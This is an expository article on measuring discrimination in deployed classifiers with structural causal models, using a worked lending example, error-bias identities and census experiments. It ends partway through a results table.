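# Discrimination in a deployed classifier, measured by writing the classifier into the causal model of the data

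## Causal models and discrimination as a causal effect

Anti-discrimination learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to find and remove unjustified differences in how automated decisions treat people of different groups, such as races or sexes. Most of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to give each new case one of two labels. A bank, for example, may train a classifier on records of the loan applications its officers approved and refused, then use it to decide new applications. An auditor who suspects discrimination could examine either the officers' decisions in the records or the classifier's decisions about new applicants. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, showed that the two audits can give different results, because a classifier may discriminate even when its training data do not. They describe the process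 that produced the records as a causal model, then replace the officers in that model with the classifier.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, M, describes how every variable in a population gets its value. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a later reference work, list four components: observed variables, unobserved factors that the model does not explain, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the unobserved factors. Each equation gives a variable's value from its direct causes and its own unobserved factors. The distribution represents how people differ. Given the values of a person's unobserved factors, the equations determine all of that person's observed variables.

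A simple model of lending needs three observed variables. The protected attribute C is the applicant's group, with c+ for the advantaged group and c- for the protected group. The feature Z is income, high or low. The label L is the decision, 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. With U for the unobserved factors, the equations are:

C = f_C(U_C)

Z = f_Z(C, U_Z)

L = f_L(C, Z, U_L)

The last equation stands for the loan officers. It takes in the applicant's group and income, together with whatever else swayed the decision.

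Every such model has a causal graph, with a node for each observed variable and an arrow to it from each of its direct causes, called its parents. Here the arrows run from C to Z, from C to L and from Z to L, so C can influence the loan decision along two paths, one direct and one through income. As Zhang and Wu (2017) point out in *Anti-discrimination learning*, the graph does not specify the exact form of the model's functions or the distribution of the unobserved factors. An analyst rarely knows either, and works from a graph based on expert knowledge or inferred from data by an algorithm.

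### A lending population

The following invented numbers fit this graph.

| | Advantaged group (c+) | Protected group (c-) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high income | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Approval rate, high income | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Approval rate, low income | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Approval rate, whole group | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The bottom row follows from the other three. The approval rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 in c+ and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 in c-. A smaller share of the protected group has a high income, which lowers the group's approval rate. This is exactly offset because the officers approve members of the protected group more often than members of the advantaged group at the same income level, by 15 percentage points at high income and 10 at low income.

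### Interventions and the truncated factorization

A causal model lets us compute the effects of changes that nobody has made. The basic tool is the hard intervention, written do(C = c) or do(c) for short, which replaces the equation for C with the constant c and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(c+), everyone in the lending population belongs to the advantaged group. The income equation then gives 70% of them a high income, and the loan equation uses both the new group and the new income.

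Intervening on a variable generally differs from selecting the people who already have a given value of it. Suppose the two groups are the same size. Among applicants who have a high income, 64% belong to c+, and the officers approve 65.5%. If an intervention gave everyone a high income, each group would still be half of the population, and the approval rate would be the plain average of 0.60 and 0.75, or 67.5%. The rates differ because C influences both income and approval, so selecting on income also changes the mix of groups.

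Calculating the result of an intervention from records alone requires an assumption about what the records leave out. The usual choice is the Markovian assumption that the causal graph contains no cycles and that the unobserved factors affecting each variable are independent of those affecting the others. In the lending model, this independence would fail if, for example, family wealth were missing from the records and raised both an applicant's income and the chance of approval.

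Under the Markovian assumption, the joint distribution of the observed variables is a product with one factor per variable, each factor being the probability of that variable given its parents. For the lending model this gives

P(c, z, l) = P(c) × P(z | c) × P(l | c, z).

An intervention on C deletes the factor for C and puts the chosen constant in the factors that remain. This is the truncated factorization formula. In general, for an intervention that sets a variable X to x, it reads

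P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(v_i | pa_i) over all variables V_i other than X, with X = x throughout,

where v is a set of values for those other variables and pa_i are the values of the parents of V_i. Adding up over the two income levels gives the approval rate after an intervention on group membership:

P(L = 1 | do(c)) = Σ_z P(L = 1 | c, z) × P(z | c).

Every term on the right-hand side is a frequency the bank can compute from its own records. This matters because the standard way to establish a causal effect is a randomised experiment, and nobody can randomly assign race or sex to loan applicants.

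### Discrimination as a total effect

Zhang, Wu and Wu start from a counterfactual question: would the decision about a person have been different if that person had belonged to the other group? Write u for one person's unobserved factors, L_c+(u) for the label that this person gets under do(c+), and L_c-(u) for the label under do(c-). The difference L_c+(u) − L_c-(u) is 1 if only membership of c+ would bring approval, −1 if only membership of c- would, and 0 if group membership makes no difference. The average of this quantity over the whole population is their measure of discrimination. Because the label is either 0 or 1, its average is just the probability of a 1, and the measure becomes

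P(L = 1 | do(c+)) − P(L = 1 | do(c-)).

This is the total effect of C on L. It includes everything that group membership does to the decision, by whatever path.

Zhang and colleagues then prove that, if C has no parents in the model, the total effect equals the difference in positive rates between the groups, P(L = 1 | c+) − P(L = 1 | c-). By the definition of conditional probability, P(L = 1 | c+) is P(L = 1, c+) divided by P(c+). The factorization turns the numerator into a sum over income levels of P(c+) × P(z | c+) × P(L = 1 | c+, z). Since C has no parents, P(c+) is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum and cancels with the denominator. The remaining sum is the truncated factorization for do(c+). The same steps work for c-.

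The difference in positive rates, also known as the risk difference, was in wide use long before anyone derived it from a causal model. The derivation makes plain what an analyst takes for granted in reading it causally. One premise is the Markovian assumption. Another is that nothing in the model causes C, which the same three researchers had defended in an earlier paper, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, on the ground that a protected attribute is an inherent trait of a person. (Some critics doubt that race or sex can be a cause in this sense at all.)

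The equality can fail badly when the attribute does have a cause. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a hypothetical automated system that decides which teachers to fire and may be penalising those who started the year with a weak class. Here C is the level of the class, and the neighbourhood of the school influences both C and the decision to fire. In their example, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of teachers with strong ones. But it would fire 13% under an intervention that gave every teacher a weak class, and about 4.4% under one that gave every teacher a strong class. The system fires the largest share of teachers with weak classes, a quarter, in high-income neighbourhoods, but only a fifth of the classes there are weak, so the plain rates barely reflect this.

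In the lending population, C has no cause, so the two calculations agree, and the total effect is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

### What a total effect of zero leaves open

An average effect of 0 is compatible with many individual decisions that depend on group membership. Counting them requires writing out the equations in full. Suppose that U_Z and U_L are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, that an applicant has a high income if U_Z is below the share in the table for the applicant's group, and that the officers approve the loan if U_L is below the matching approval rate. Then 30% of people would have a high income as members of c+ and a low one as members of c-. Of these people, 30% would get the loan only as members of c+, which makes 9% of the population. The other 70% of people would have the same income either way. Of these, 15% of those with a high income and 10% of those with a low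 one would get the loan only as members of c-, which also makes 9% of the population. The decision therefore depends on group membership for 18% of applicants, even though the total effect is 0.

These individual counts depend on the chosen equations. Other equations could reproduce every rate in the table but give different counts, and no amount of data would distinguish them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) discusses this limit at some length. The population average does not have this problem, which is one reason to prefer it as a measure.

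Two groups can also have equal overall rates but different rates within subgroups. In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) constructed an example in which a university admits about 43% of its female applicants and 43% of its male applicants, with equal rates for women and men within each of two majors. Among applicants with low test scores, the admission rate is 5 or 6 percentage points higher for men, depending on the major. Among those with high scores, it is 10 points higher for women. The researchers conclude that such a university cannot claim to be free of discrimination. Their example favors women in some subgroups and men in others, whereas in the lending population the protected group has the higher approval rate at both income levels and loses its overall advantage only because its incomes are lower.

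Whether the lending records are free of discrimination therefore depends on whether the path through income is acceptable. Zhang and Wu argue that a lender can often justify using income, since it is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone who earns too little to repay it. On that view, the total effect should not include the path through income, and the lending population favours the protected group. The opposite view is also defensible. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, yet individual departments admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, because women had applied more often to the most selective departments. Loftus and colleagues note that the outcome may still be unfair, since socialisation and education had steered women towards those departments. A causal model can separate the paths using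 path-specific effects, but it cannot determine which paths are acceptable. Zhang and colleagues chose the total effect in their work on prediction because it is the easiest to interpret and estimate, and they left other measures for later.

### The causal view in 2016 and 2017

A causal definition of discrimination has a basis in law. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 US Supreme Court decision on housing, which requires a plaintiff to show a strong causal connection between the practice at issue and the statistical disparity. In machine learning, Zhang and Wu found in a 2017 review that existing methods relied mainly on correlations, and that a few studies, many from their own group, had only very recently treated discrimination as a causal effect. By 2020, Makhlouf and colleagues had surveyed nineteen causal definitions of fairness and described the need for causality as widely accepted.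 Auditing practice has changed more slowly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) still describes the standard procedure as computing a single number, such as the difference in positive rates, and comparing it with a fixed threshold.

In 2017 one popular remedy for discrimination was to clean the training data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, had developed several ways to do this. They changed some labels, reweighted the records, or duplicated some records and dropped others, until the difference in positive rates in the data was 0. They reasoned that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data would probably make predictions that were free of discrimination, or at least less discriminatory. They tested this on US census records, predicting whether a person earns more than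 $50,000 a year, and cleaned only the training data. A decision tree trained on the original records gave men the positive label more often than women by 16.5 percentage points. Removing sex from the data did not help (16.7 points). After one of the resampling methods, accuracy dropped only from 86.1% to 84.3%, and the gap fell to 3.3 points, though it was still not 0 as it was in the training data.

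Zhang and colleagues put the assumption more strongly in their 2016 causal framework, writing that their own cleaning method could ensure that models built on the cleaned data would not discriminate. But the same paper also tested a competing method, which alters the features so that they no longer reveal the protected attribute. That method reduced the indirect effect of sex (the part that runs through other attributes, here marital status) to 0.050 in the training data, right at the researchers' limit of 0.05. In the predictions of two classifiers trained on those data, the effect was 0.167 and 0.168. The researchers took this as a weakness of the competing method. A year later they examined the assumption itself and observed that no theory showed how likely a classifier trained on clean data was to be fair, or how fair it would be.

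The lending records are the simplest case of the assumption. Their difference in approval rates is already 0, so a bank that measures discrimination by the total effect doesn't need to clean them and, if the assumption holds, can train its classifier on them unchanged.

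## Writing the classifier into the causal model

Suppose the bank trains a classifier on the officers' records and then lets it decide every new application. The applicants are much the same as before, and group membership still influences their incomes in the same way. Only the step that turns an application into a decision has changed, and the causal model represents that step with a single equation.

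### Replacing one equation

The analyst takes M, the model that generated the records, and replaces its equation for the label with L = h(C, Z), leaving everything else unchanged. The result is the modified model, M_h.

| Variable | M (officers decide) | M_h (classifier decides) |
|---|---|---|
| Group | C = f_C(U_C) | C = f_C(U_C) |
| Income | Z = f_Z(C, U_Z) | Z = f_Z(C, U_Z) |
| Decision | L = f_L(C, Z, U_L) | L = h(C, Z) |

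With more features the table has more rows, but the last is still the only one that changes.

To fill in h for the lending population, take the classifier that agrees with the officers as often as possible. For each combination of group and income, its best prediction is the decision that the officers made more often. They approved most high-income applicants in both groups (60% and 75%) and refused most low-income applicants in both groups (80% and 70%). The most accurate classifier therefore approves exactly the applicants with a high income:

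h(C, Z) = 1 if Z is high, and 0 if Z is low.

The classifier matches the officers' decision for 66% of applicants in the advantaged group and 72% in the protected group. No classifier with these inputs could do better, because the officers' decisions also depended on factors missing from the records. In M_h, each group's approval rate equals its share of high-income applicants, 70% in c+ and 40% in c-, whereas the officers approved 48% of each group.

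Keeping the other equations assumes that new cases in deployment come from the same population as the training data, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the usual assumption in machine learning. This assumption would fail if, say, the bank began to advertise in richer districts, or if applicants learned what leads to a favourable decision and changed their behaviour. The equations for C or Z would then need changing too.

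### Four measures of discrimination

With two models and a set of training records, "the discrimination" could refer to several numbers, of which Zhang and colleagues distinguish four. They write D for the training data and D_h for the same records relabelled by the classifier, so that each person keeps the recorded group and features but gets the classifier's decision instead of the officers'. Applying the same measure (here the total effect) to each model and dataset gives the following.

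| | Officers' decisions | Classifier's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | DE_M | DE_Mh |
| Training records | DE_D | DE_Dh |

Nobody can observe the two population quantities directly, because M is unknown. The two quantities from the records are estimates of them.

An experiment in the same paper computes all four quantities. The researchers learned a causal model from US census records, with sex as C and income as L, and treated it as the truth, so the population quantities were known. The discrimination in this population, DE_M, was 0.130. They drew 100 training sets of 500 people each and trained a decision tree on each set. On average, DE_D was 0.131, DE_Dh was 0.145 and DE_Mh was 0.139.

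Of these, only DE_Mh describes the classifier in deployment. DE_M and DE_D describe a decision process that the bank has retired. DE_Dh describes the classifier, but only for people whose applications the officers have already decided. DE_Dh is still the natural estimate of DE_Mh, since the relabelled records resemble a sample from M_h. The resemblance is imperfect because the learning algorithm fitted h to these particular records, including their chance patterns, and did not use the records of new applicants. In the experiment, the difference between DE_Dh and DE_Mh shrank as the training sets grew. With 10,000 people in each training set, both averaged 0.138 for the decision tree.

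### The replacement as a soft intervention

A hard intervention on the label sets it to a constant. The bank would approve everyone under do(L = 1) and refuse everyone under do(L = 0). In both cases group membership could no longer affect the decision, so the total effect would be 0 whatever the bank had done before. Deploying a classifier is a soft intervention, which replaces the label's equation with another function instead of a constant, so the decision still varies with the applicant. *Fair Multiple Decision Making Through Soft Interventions* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) described deployment this way and wrote it do(h). *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, had made the same replacement without using the term.

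The name is useful because it brings a method of calculation with it. A hard intervention deletes a factor from the joint distribution. A soft intervention swaps one factor for another. In the lending model, do(h) gives

P(c, z, l | do(h)) = P(c) × P(z | c) × P_h(l | c, z),

where P_h(l | c, z) is 1 if h(c, z) = l and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues justify the swap by three properties of an intervention on a variable. The variables that it does not influence keep their distribution, every other variable keeps its own mechanism, and the variable itself follows the new function.

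Measuring discrimination in M_h takes a soft intervention on the label and a hard one on group membership at the same time:

P(L = 1 | do(c), do(h)) = Σ_z P_h(1 | c, z) × P(z | c).

The bank knows h because it built the classifier, and it can estimate P(z | c) from its records. It can therefore calculate the classifier's effect before applying it to any applicant.

Hard and soft interventions also differ when an analyst selects the people who received a particular decision. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, point out that everyone has the value x after do(X = x), so selecting the people with that value selects everyone, whereas after a soft intervention it selects a subgroup. Suppose again that the two groups are the same size. Under do(L = 1), half of all borrowers would belong to the protected group, as they did when the officers decided. Under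 do(h), only 36% would. Anything the bank later measures among its borrowers, such as their default rate, will reflect this new mix.

### Changes in the causal graph

*Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) updates the graph by deleting the arrows into the variable from its old parents and drawing an arrow from each input of the new function. The resulting graph must contain no cycle. In the lending model, the officers' decision had arrows from both group and income. The most accurate classifier uses only income, so the arrow from C to L disappears and only the path from C through Z to L remains.

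The new function may also use variables that the old one ignored. Correa and Bareinboim illustrate this with a school that offers tutoring. At first, whether students seek tutoring depends on how motivated they are. The school then requires it for students with low grades and offers it to nobody else. This removes the arrow from motivation to tutoring and adds one from past grades to tutoring, whereas a hard intervention can only remove arrows.

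A new arrow can complete a path from the protected attribute to the decision. Suppose the lending records included the applicant's postcode, the officers ignored it, and group membership influences where people live. M has an arrow from C to postcode but none out of postcode. If the classifier uses postcodes, M_h gains an arrow from postcode to L. Group membership then affects decisions through a path that an audit of the officers could not have found, because it did not exist when they made the decisions.

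The choice of inputs determines the path even when the predictions are the same. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim constructed an extreme example based on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In their artificial population, race, criminal record and a third demographic variable always coincide. One classifier uses only race, another only the criminal record, and another only the demographic variable. All three have the largest possible difference in error rates between the races. But race affects the first classifier's predictions directly and the second's through the criminal record. It does not affect the third's, because the demographic variable is only correlated with race, so an intervention on race would not change those predictions.

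If L influences a variable, directly or through other variables, h cannot use that variable as an input without creating a cycle. For example, the bank could not decide on a loan by looking at what the applicant later bought with it.

Replacing the officers with the classifier also removes the unobserved factors behind the decision. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) defines an intervention so that the new function shares no unobserved factors with the model it enters, and a deterministic classifier has none. Two applicants with the same group and income could get different decisions from the officers, depending on U_L, but in M_h they always get the same decision.

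This removes some of the hidden confounding that can spoil an audit. (Hidden confounding means that an unrecorded factor influences two of the variables at once.) Consider three cases:

- Unrecorded family wealth raises both income and the chance of approval, so the records exaggerate how much the officers cared about income. In M_h wealth can reach the decision only by way of income, and the effect of income on the decision is whatever h makes it.
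- Let C be religion, and suppose that the region where people grew up influences both their religion and how officers treat them. The difference in approval rates is then no longer the total effect of religion on the officers' decisions. The classifier does not see the region, so this link is absent from M_h.
- Region influences both religion and income. The shares of 70% and 40% with a high income now mix the effect of religion with that of region, and replacing the equation for L does nothing to separate them.

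In general, the replacement removes hidden confounding between the label and the other variables, but leaves any confounding between C and Z. An auditor may therefore be able to measure a classifier's discrimination even when the officers' discrimination can't be measured. The old confounding may still have affected h during training, for example by making income look more important than it was to the officers, but the auditor can examine h directly.

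### Replacing the label or adding a prediction

All this assumes that the label is a decision, and that the classifier takes over from whoever used to make it. Many classifiers are trained on outcomes instead. A bank might train on whether past borrowers repaid, and COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Deploying such a classifier does not replace the process that determines whether people repay loans or commit crimes, so writing h in place of that process would produce a model in which the bank's prediction causes the borrower to repay.

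When L is an outcome, its equation should stay in the model, and the prediction should be added as a new variable, L̂ = h(C, Z). Zhang and Bareinboim model COMPAS this way, as do Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) in *Mind the Gap*, a study of how predictions and decisions can amplify disparities. In their earlier reference work, Plečko and Bareinboim described prediction in general as adding a mechanism to the model that is "under our control".

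With both variables in the model, an analyst can ask how often the prediction is wrong. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS more often made a false prediction of reoffending for African-Americans than for white defendants. Stating this requires the true outcome and the prediction for the same person:

P(L̂ = 1 | c-, L = 0) − P(L̂ = 1 | c+, L = 0),

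where 1 stands for reoffending, whether predicted or actual. Zhang and Bareinboim go on to divide such differences by causal path. To isolate the direct part, they imagine a white defendant who does not reoffend, change the race that the tool receives as input, and hold the defendant's criminal record and other characteristics fixed. If the prediction changes, the tool is discriminating directly.

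M_h cannot represent any of this because it contains only one label. Hu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the same symbol for the recorded and predicted decisions, and that readers can tell which is meant by whether the probability is from before or after the intervention. This is enough to compare the two approval rates, but not to express how often the classifier and the officers disagree about the same applicant.

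Adding the prediction also makes such comparisons possible for past decisions. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) puts the label, the prediction and the training loss (the penalty for errors that the learning algorithm tries to minimise) in one model. The paper then swaps in different functions for the prediction and compares the prediction's disparity with the label's. The model also lets the classifier use consequences of the label as inputs. This would create a cycle in M_h, but it is normal in, say, a medical classifier that predicts a disease from its symptoms.

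Replacement has a different advantage. In M_h, every variable that depends on the decision responds to the classifier. If a loan helps an applicant buy a car and the car leads to a better job, M_h includes the classifier's effect on the job. An added prediction has no arrows leading out of it, so the rest of the model behaves as though the officers were still deciding. Hu and colleagues needed replacement because they studied several classifiers whose decisions influence one another.

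When nothing in the model depends on L, which Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity, the two versions give the same total effect on the classifier's decisions, because the calculation uses only group, income and h, which are the same in both. In the lending example, both versions give approval rates of 70% and 40%. The label's own total effect, however, has a different meaning in each version. If the table had shown repayment rates instead of approval rates, a difference of 0 would mean that the two groups of borrowers repay equally often, which would not show whether the bank discriminates.

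A full model of repayment must also include the loan decision. The prediction influences this decision, which affects repayment because applicants can repay only loans they receive. *Mind the Gap* distinguishes decisions from the predictions that inform them. For example, a university may base admission decisions on predictions of whether applicants will graduate. Plečko and Bareinboim observe that much fairness research considers only the prediction, without specifying how it will be used.

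The same paper also shows that the nature of the label does not fully settle the choice. In its main example, a company automates its hiring. The label L is the human managers' past decision, yet the prediction still enters as an additional variable. L then stands for what the managers would have decided about an applicant. This is a sensible way to compare the managers with the classifier. But a model of the effects of hiring itself has to replace the equation for L with the classifier, because the managers' hypothetical decisions no longer determine who is hired.

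### What to write in the new equation

So far h has been a fixed function of the recorded attributes that outputs a decision. Real systems vary, and the new equation should match the system in use.

A lender may withhold group membership from the classifier, often for legal reasons. This deletes the arrow from C to L and rules out a direct effect, but it can change the effects of the remaining inputs. Ashurst and colleagues give an example in which human reviewers score job applicants. The reviewers give degrees in mathematics and statistics 5 points each, but add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. A model trained to predict the scores from the degree alone will give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the whole gap now comes through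 the degree, which contributed nothing to the gap in the reviewers' scores. Someone who judged the path through degrees acceptable in the causal model of the reviewers' scores would have to reconsider that judgment when the classifier replaces the reviewers.

In the lending example, the most accurate classifier makes the same decisions whether or not it sees the applicant's group, but its score, the estimated probability of approval behind each decision, does change. If the classifier sees the group, high-income applicants score 0.60 or 0.75 depending on their group, and if it does not, they all score 0.655.

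The modeller has to choose whether to put the classifier's score or its decision in the causal model. When the classifier takes the group as an input, the average score is 0.48 in both groups, so an audit of the scores would find no total effect. But with a cut-off of one half, approval rates differ by 30 percentage points between the groups. The right choice is the one that directly affects the applicant, which is the decision if the bank approves or refuses applications, and the score if the bank uses it to set an interest rate.

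Some systems decide partly by chance. For example, the bank might approve each applicant with a probability equal to the score. Correa and Bareinboim treat this as a stochastic intervention, which sets the distribution of a variable instead of its value. The equation becomes L = h(C, Z, U_h), where U_h is a new noise term independent of everything else in the model. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) includes a noise term of this kind for probabilistic models. P_h(1 | c, z) can then take any value between 0 and 1. If the bank used the scores that take group into account, random approval would exactly reproduce the officers' approval rates, and therefore the total effect of 0. Individual results would still differ, because the bank's random numbers are independent of the officers' reasons. If the scores ignored group and the groups were of equal size, random approval would approve 54%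 of c+ and 42% of c-.

A classifier that humans can override is harder to represent because part of the old mechanism remains in use. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory of interpreting AI systems, distinguishes soft interventions from a broader class, interventionals, in which the new mechanism may depend on the one it replaces. If the officers accept the classifier's decision for a random 80% of applicants and decide the rest as before, the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 65.6% in c+ and 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 41.6% in c-. The difference between the groups shrinks from 30 percentage points to 24.

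Real overrides are unlikely to be random. An officer may reverse a refusal after meeting the applicant, or because of something that isn't in the records. The equation then has to keep the officer's unobserved factors and becomes L = g(C, Z, h(C, Z), U_L). This goes beyond the definition in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, which allows the new function only fresh unobserved factors. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a wider form that allows both the old factors and new noise. But keeping U_L also keeps any hidden confounding that came with it. The bank also cannot learn g from the old records, because the officers in them had no recommendation to accept or reject. It would have to observe officers working with the classifier.

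## Measuring total discrimination in the predictions

The officers' decisions have a total effect of 0, while the classifier trained to imitate them approves 70% of one group and 40% of the other. The classifier's total effect is the same measure the auditor applied to M, computed on M_h.

### The total effect in the modified model

For each group, the auditor finds the feature values that h approves and adds up the shares of the group that have them. The total effect is the difference between the two sums:

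DE_Mh is the sum of P(z | c+) over all z with h(c+, z) = 1, minus the sum of P(z | c-) over all z with h(c-, z) = 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this equals the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions. The proof for the officers' decisions also applies here because it requires only the Markovian assumption and a protected attribute without causes. Both conditions still hold when h is written into the label's equation.

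In the lending population, h approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. The first sum is therefore 0.70, the second is 0.40, and the total effect is 0.30, although it is 0 in the training data.

The officers approved the protected group at higher rates, which made up for its lower incomes. The classifier reproduces only the officers' majority decision at each income level, which is the same for both groups, so its predictions no longer offset the protected group's lower incomes.

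The classifier also changes how group membership affects individual applicants. Under the equations used earlier to count individual cases, the officers' decision depended on group membership for 18% of applicants. Half of them would have got the loan only as members of one group, and half only as members of the other. The classifier's decision depends on group membership for the 30% of applicants who would have a high income only as members of the advantaged group, c+, and all of them would get the loan only as members of that group.

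The auditor runs h on a sample of applicants and compares the share approved in each group. This avoids listing the feature values, which would be impossible with hundreds of features. The calculation uses each applicant's group and features but not the officers' decisions, so it also works on applications that no officer has seen.

### The identity for error bias

Suppose the training records match the lending table exactly, so DE_D is 0 and DE_Dh, the discrimination in the relabelled records, is 0.30. The difference between the two depends only on the classifier's errors.

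Take one group and compare the two decisions about each person. A false positive is someone the classifier approves and the officers refused. A false negative is someone the classifier refuses and the officers approved. The classifier's approval rate is the share of people approved by both plus the share of false positives. The officers' approval rate is the share approved by both plus the share of false negatives. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves false positives minus false negatives. Doing this for each group, and then subtracting the result for c- from the result for c+, gives

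DE_Dh − DE_D = (FP+ − FN+) − (FP- − FN-),

where FP+ and FN+ are the false positives and false negatives as shares of everyone in the advantaged group, and FP- and FN- are the same shares in the protected group. The right-hand side is the quantity that Zhang and colleagues call the error bias. The discrimination in the relabelled data is therefore the discrimination in the original data plus the error bias.

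For the lending records, the shares are as follows.

| | Advantaged group (c+) | Protected group (c-) |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| False negatives | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 |
| Difference | 0.22 | −0.08 |

The error bias is 0.22 − (−0.08) = 0.30. Since the data contribute nothing, it accounts for all of the discrimination in the predictions.

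Zhang and colleagues prove the identity by a slightly different route. For each combination of feature values, they subtract the officers' approval rate from the classifier's decision, then average over the group. For c+ this gives 0.70 × (1 − 0.60) + 0.30 × (0 − 0.20), which is again 0.22. (The margin complement, a quantity from later work, is a similar difference for a single person.)

The identity is arithmetic, so it needs no causal model and holds for any two sets of yes-or-no decisions about the same people, whether or not the classifier learned from those records. It also holds for the whole population, with DE_M and DE_Mh in place of the two quantities from the data. The word "false" means only that the classifier disagrees with the recorded label. If the officers treated someone unjustly, a classifier's reversal of their decision still counts as an error. *Fairness Evaluation in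 Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines how far error rates measured against recorded labels can differ from those measured against true labels.

### Accuracy and discrimination

A classifier that reproduces every label has no error bias, and its predictions contain exactly the discrimination in its data. For imperfect classifiers, *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) describes discrimination in the model as independent of discrimination in the data. It also notes that a small error rate can produce large discrimination, while a large error rate may produce none.

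The first possibility is easiest to see when one group is small. Suppose the protected group makes up 5% of applicants and the officers approve 48% of each group. A classifier copies their decisions, except that out of every 100 protected applicants, it refuses 40 of the 48 whom the officers approved. It is wrong about only 2% of all applicants, but it approves 48% of the advantaged group and 8% of the protected group. A bank that looked only at the overall accuracy of 98% would have no reason to suspect this gap.

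The identity implies that the error bias cannot be larger than the sum of the two groups' error rates, so "independent" is too strong. In the previous example, these rates are 0 and 0.40, and the discrimination is as large as the limit allows. In the lending example they are 0.34 and 0.28, so the errors could have moved the total effect by up to 0.62 in either direction. They moved it by 0.30 because most errors in the advantaged group are approvals and most errors in the protected group are refusals. An auditor who knows that a classifier rarely errs in either group can therefore be confident that its predictions contain about as much discrimination as its training data.

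When the data contain discrimination, a classifier without error bias preserves it, and removing it from the predictions requires an error bias of the opposite sign. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives an example from the Adult dataset, a set of US census records in which the positive label is an income above $50,000. Women have this label less often than men. When the researchers adjusted the decision threshold to bring the groups' positive rates closer together, the average error changed little, but the number of false positives among women clearly rose. Some such change was unavoidable. If women's recorded rate is 13 percentage points lower, equal predicted rates require women's false positives minus false negatives to exceed men's by exactly 13 points. The extra positives are mistakes if the label records a measured income, but they may be corrections if it records a biased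 past decision.

### Error bias and equalized odds

Error bias differs from equalized odds, a widely used fairness criterion that also concerns false positives and false negatives. Equalized odds requires the classifier to wrongly approve the same fraction of both groups among people whose true label is negative, and to wrongly refuse the same fraction of both among people whose true label is positive. Error bias instead divides the number of each kind of error by the size of the whole group, then subtracts one result from the other.

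Zero error bias therefore does not imply equalized odds. Suppose that the bank copies the officers' decisions perfectly for the protected group but holds a lottery for the advantaged group, in which 48% win a loan, the same share that the officers approved. False positives and false negatives each make up 0.48 × 0.52, or about 25%, of the advantaged group, so they cancel and the error bias is 0. But the bank approves 48% of the advantaged applicants whom the officers refused and refuses 52% of those whom they approved, compared with none in either case for the protected group.

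Equalized odds does not imply zero error bias either. Let the classifier wrongly approve a fraction a of the people with a negative label in each group, and wrongly refuse a fraction b of those with a positive label. If p is a group's recorded positive rate, its false positives minus false negatives come to a(1 − p) − bp, which equals a − (a + b)p. Subtracting across the groups gives an error bias of −(a + b) × DE_D, so

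DE_Dh = (1 − a − b) × DE_D.

With a recorded difference of 0.13, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the predictions would show a difference of 0.078. The error bias of −0.052 removes only part of the discrimination. Equalized odds guarantees zero error bias only when DE_D is 0, as in the lending records, or when the classifier makes no errors.

The lending classifier violates both criteria. Among applicants whom the officers refused, it wrongly approves 54% (0.28/0.52) of the advantaged group and 19% of the protected group. Among applicants whom the officers approved, it wrongly refuses 12.5% of the advantaged group and 37.5% of the protected group.

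### The experiment on census records

The full results of Zhang and colleagues' census experiment give some indication of how much error bias ordinary learning algorithms produce. Discrimination in the experiment's population was 0.130. They built this semi-synthetic population from 11 attributes in the Adult dataset, including age, education, occupation and marital status. They reduced each attribute to two values because many combinations were too rare, then learned the causal model with the open-source program Tetrad.

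Besides the 100 training sets of 500 people, they generated 100 sets of 2,000 and 100 of 10,000. On every set they trained a decision tree and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two labels. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets. These are the square roots of the variances the paper reports, and are on the same scale as the averages.

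| Training records | Data (DE_D) | Tree, relabelled data (DE_Dh) | Tree, population (DE_Mh) | SVM, relabelled data (DE_Dh) | SVM, population (DE_Mh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.131 (0.040) | 0.145 (0.064) | 0.139 (0.059) | 0.132 (0.091) | 0.125 (0.082) |
| 2,000 | 0.131 (0.022) | 0.129 (0.033) | 0.130 (0.031) | 0.121 (0.086) | 0.120 (0.084) |
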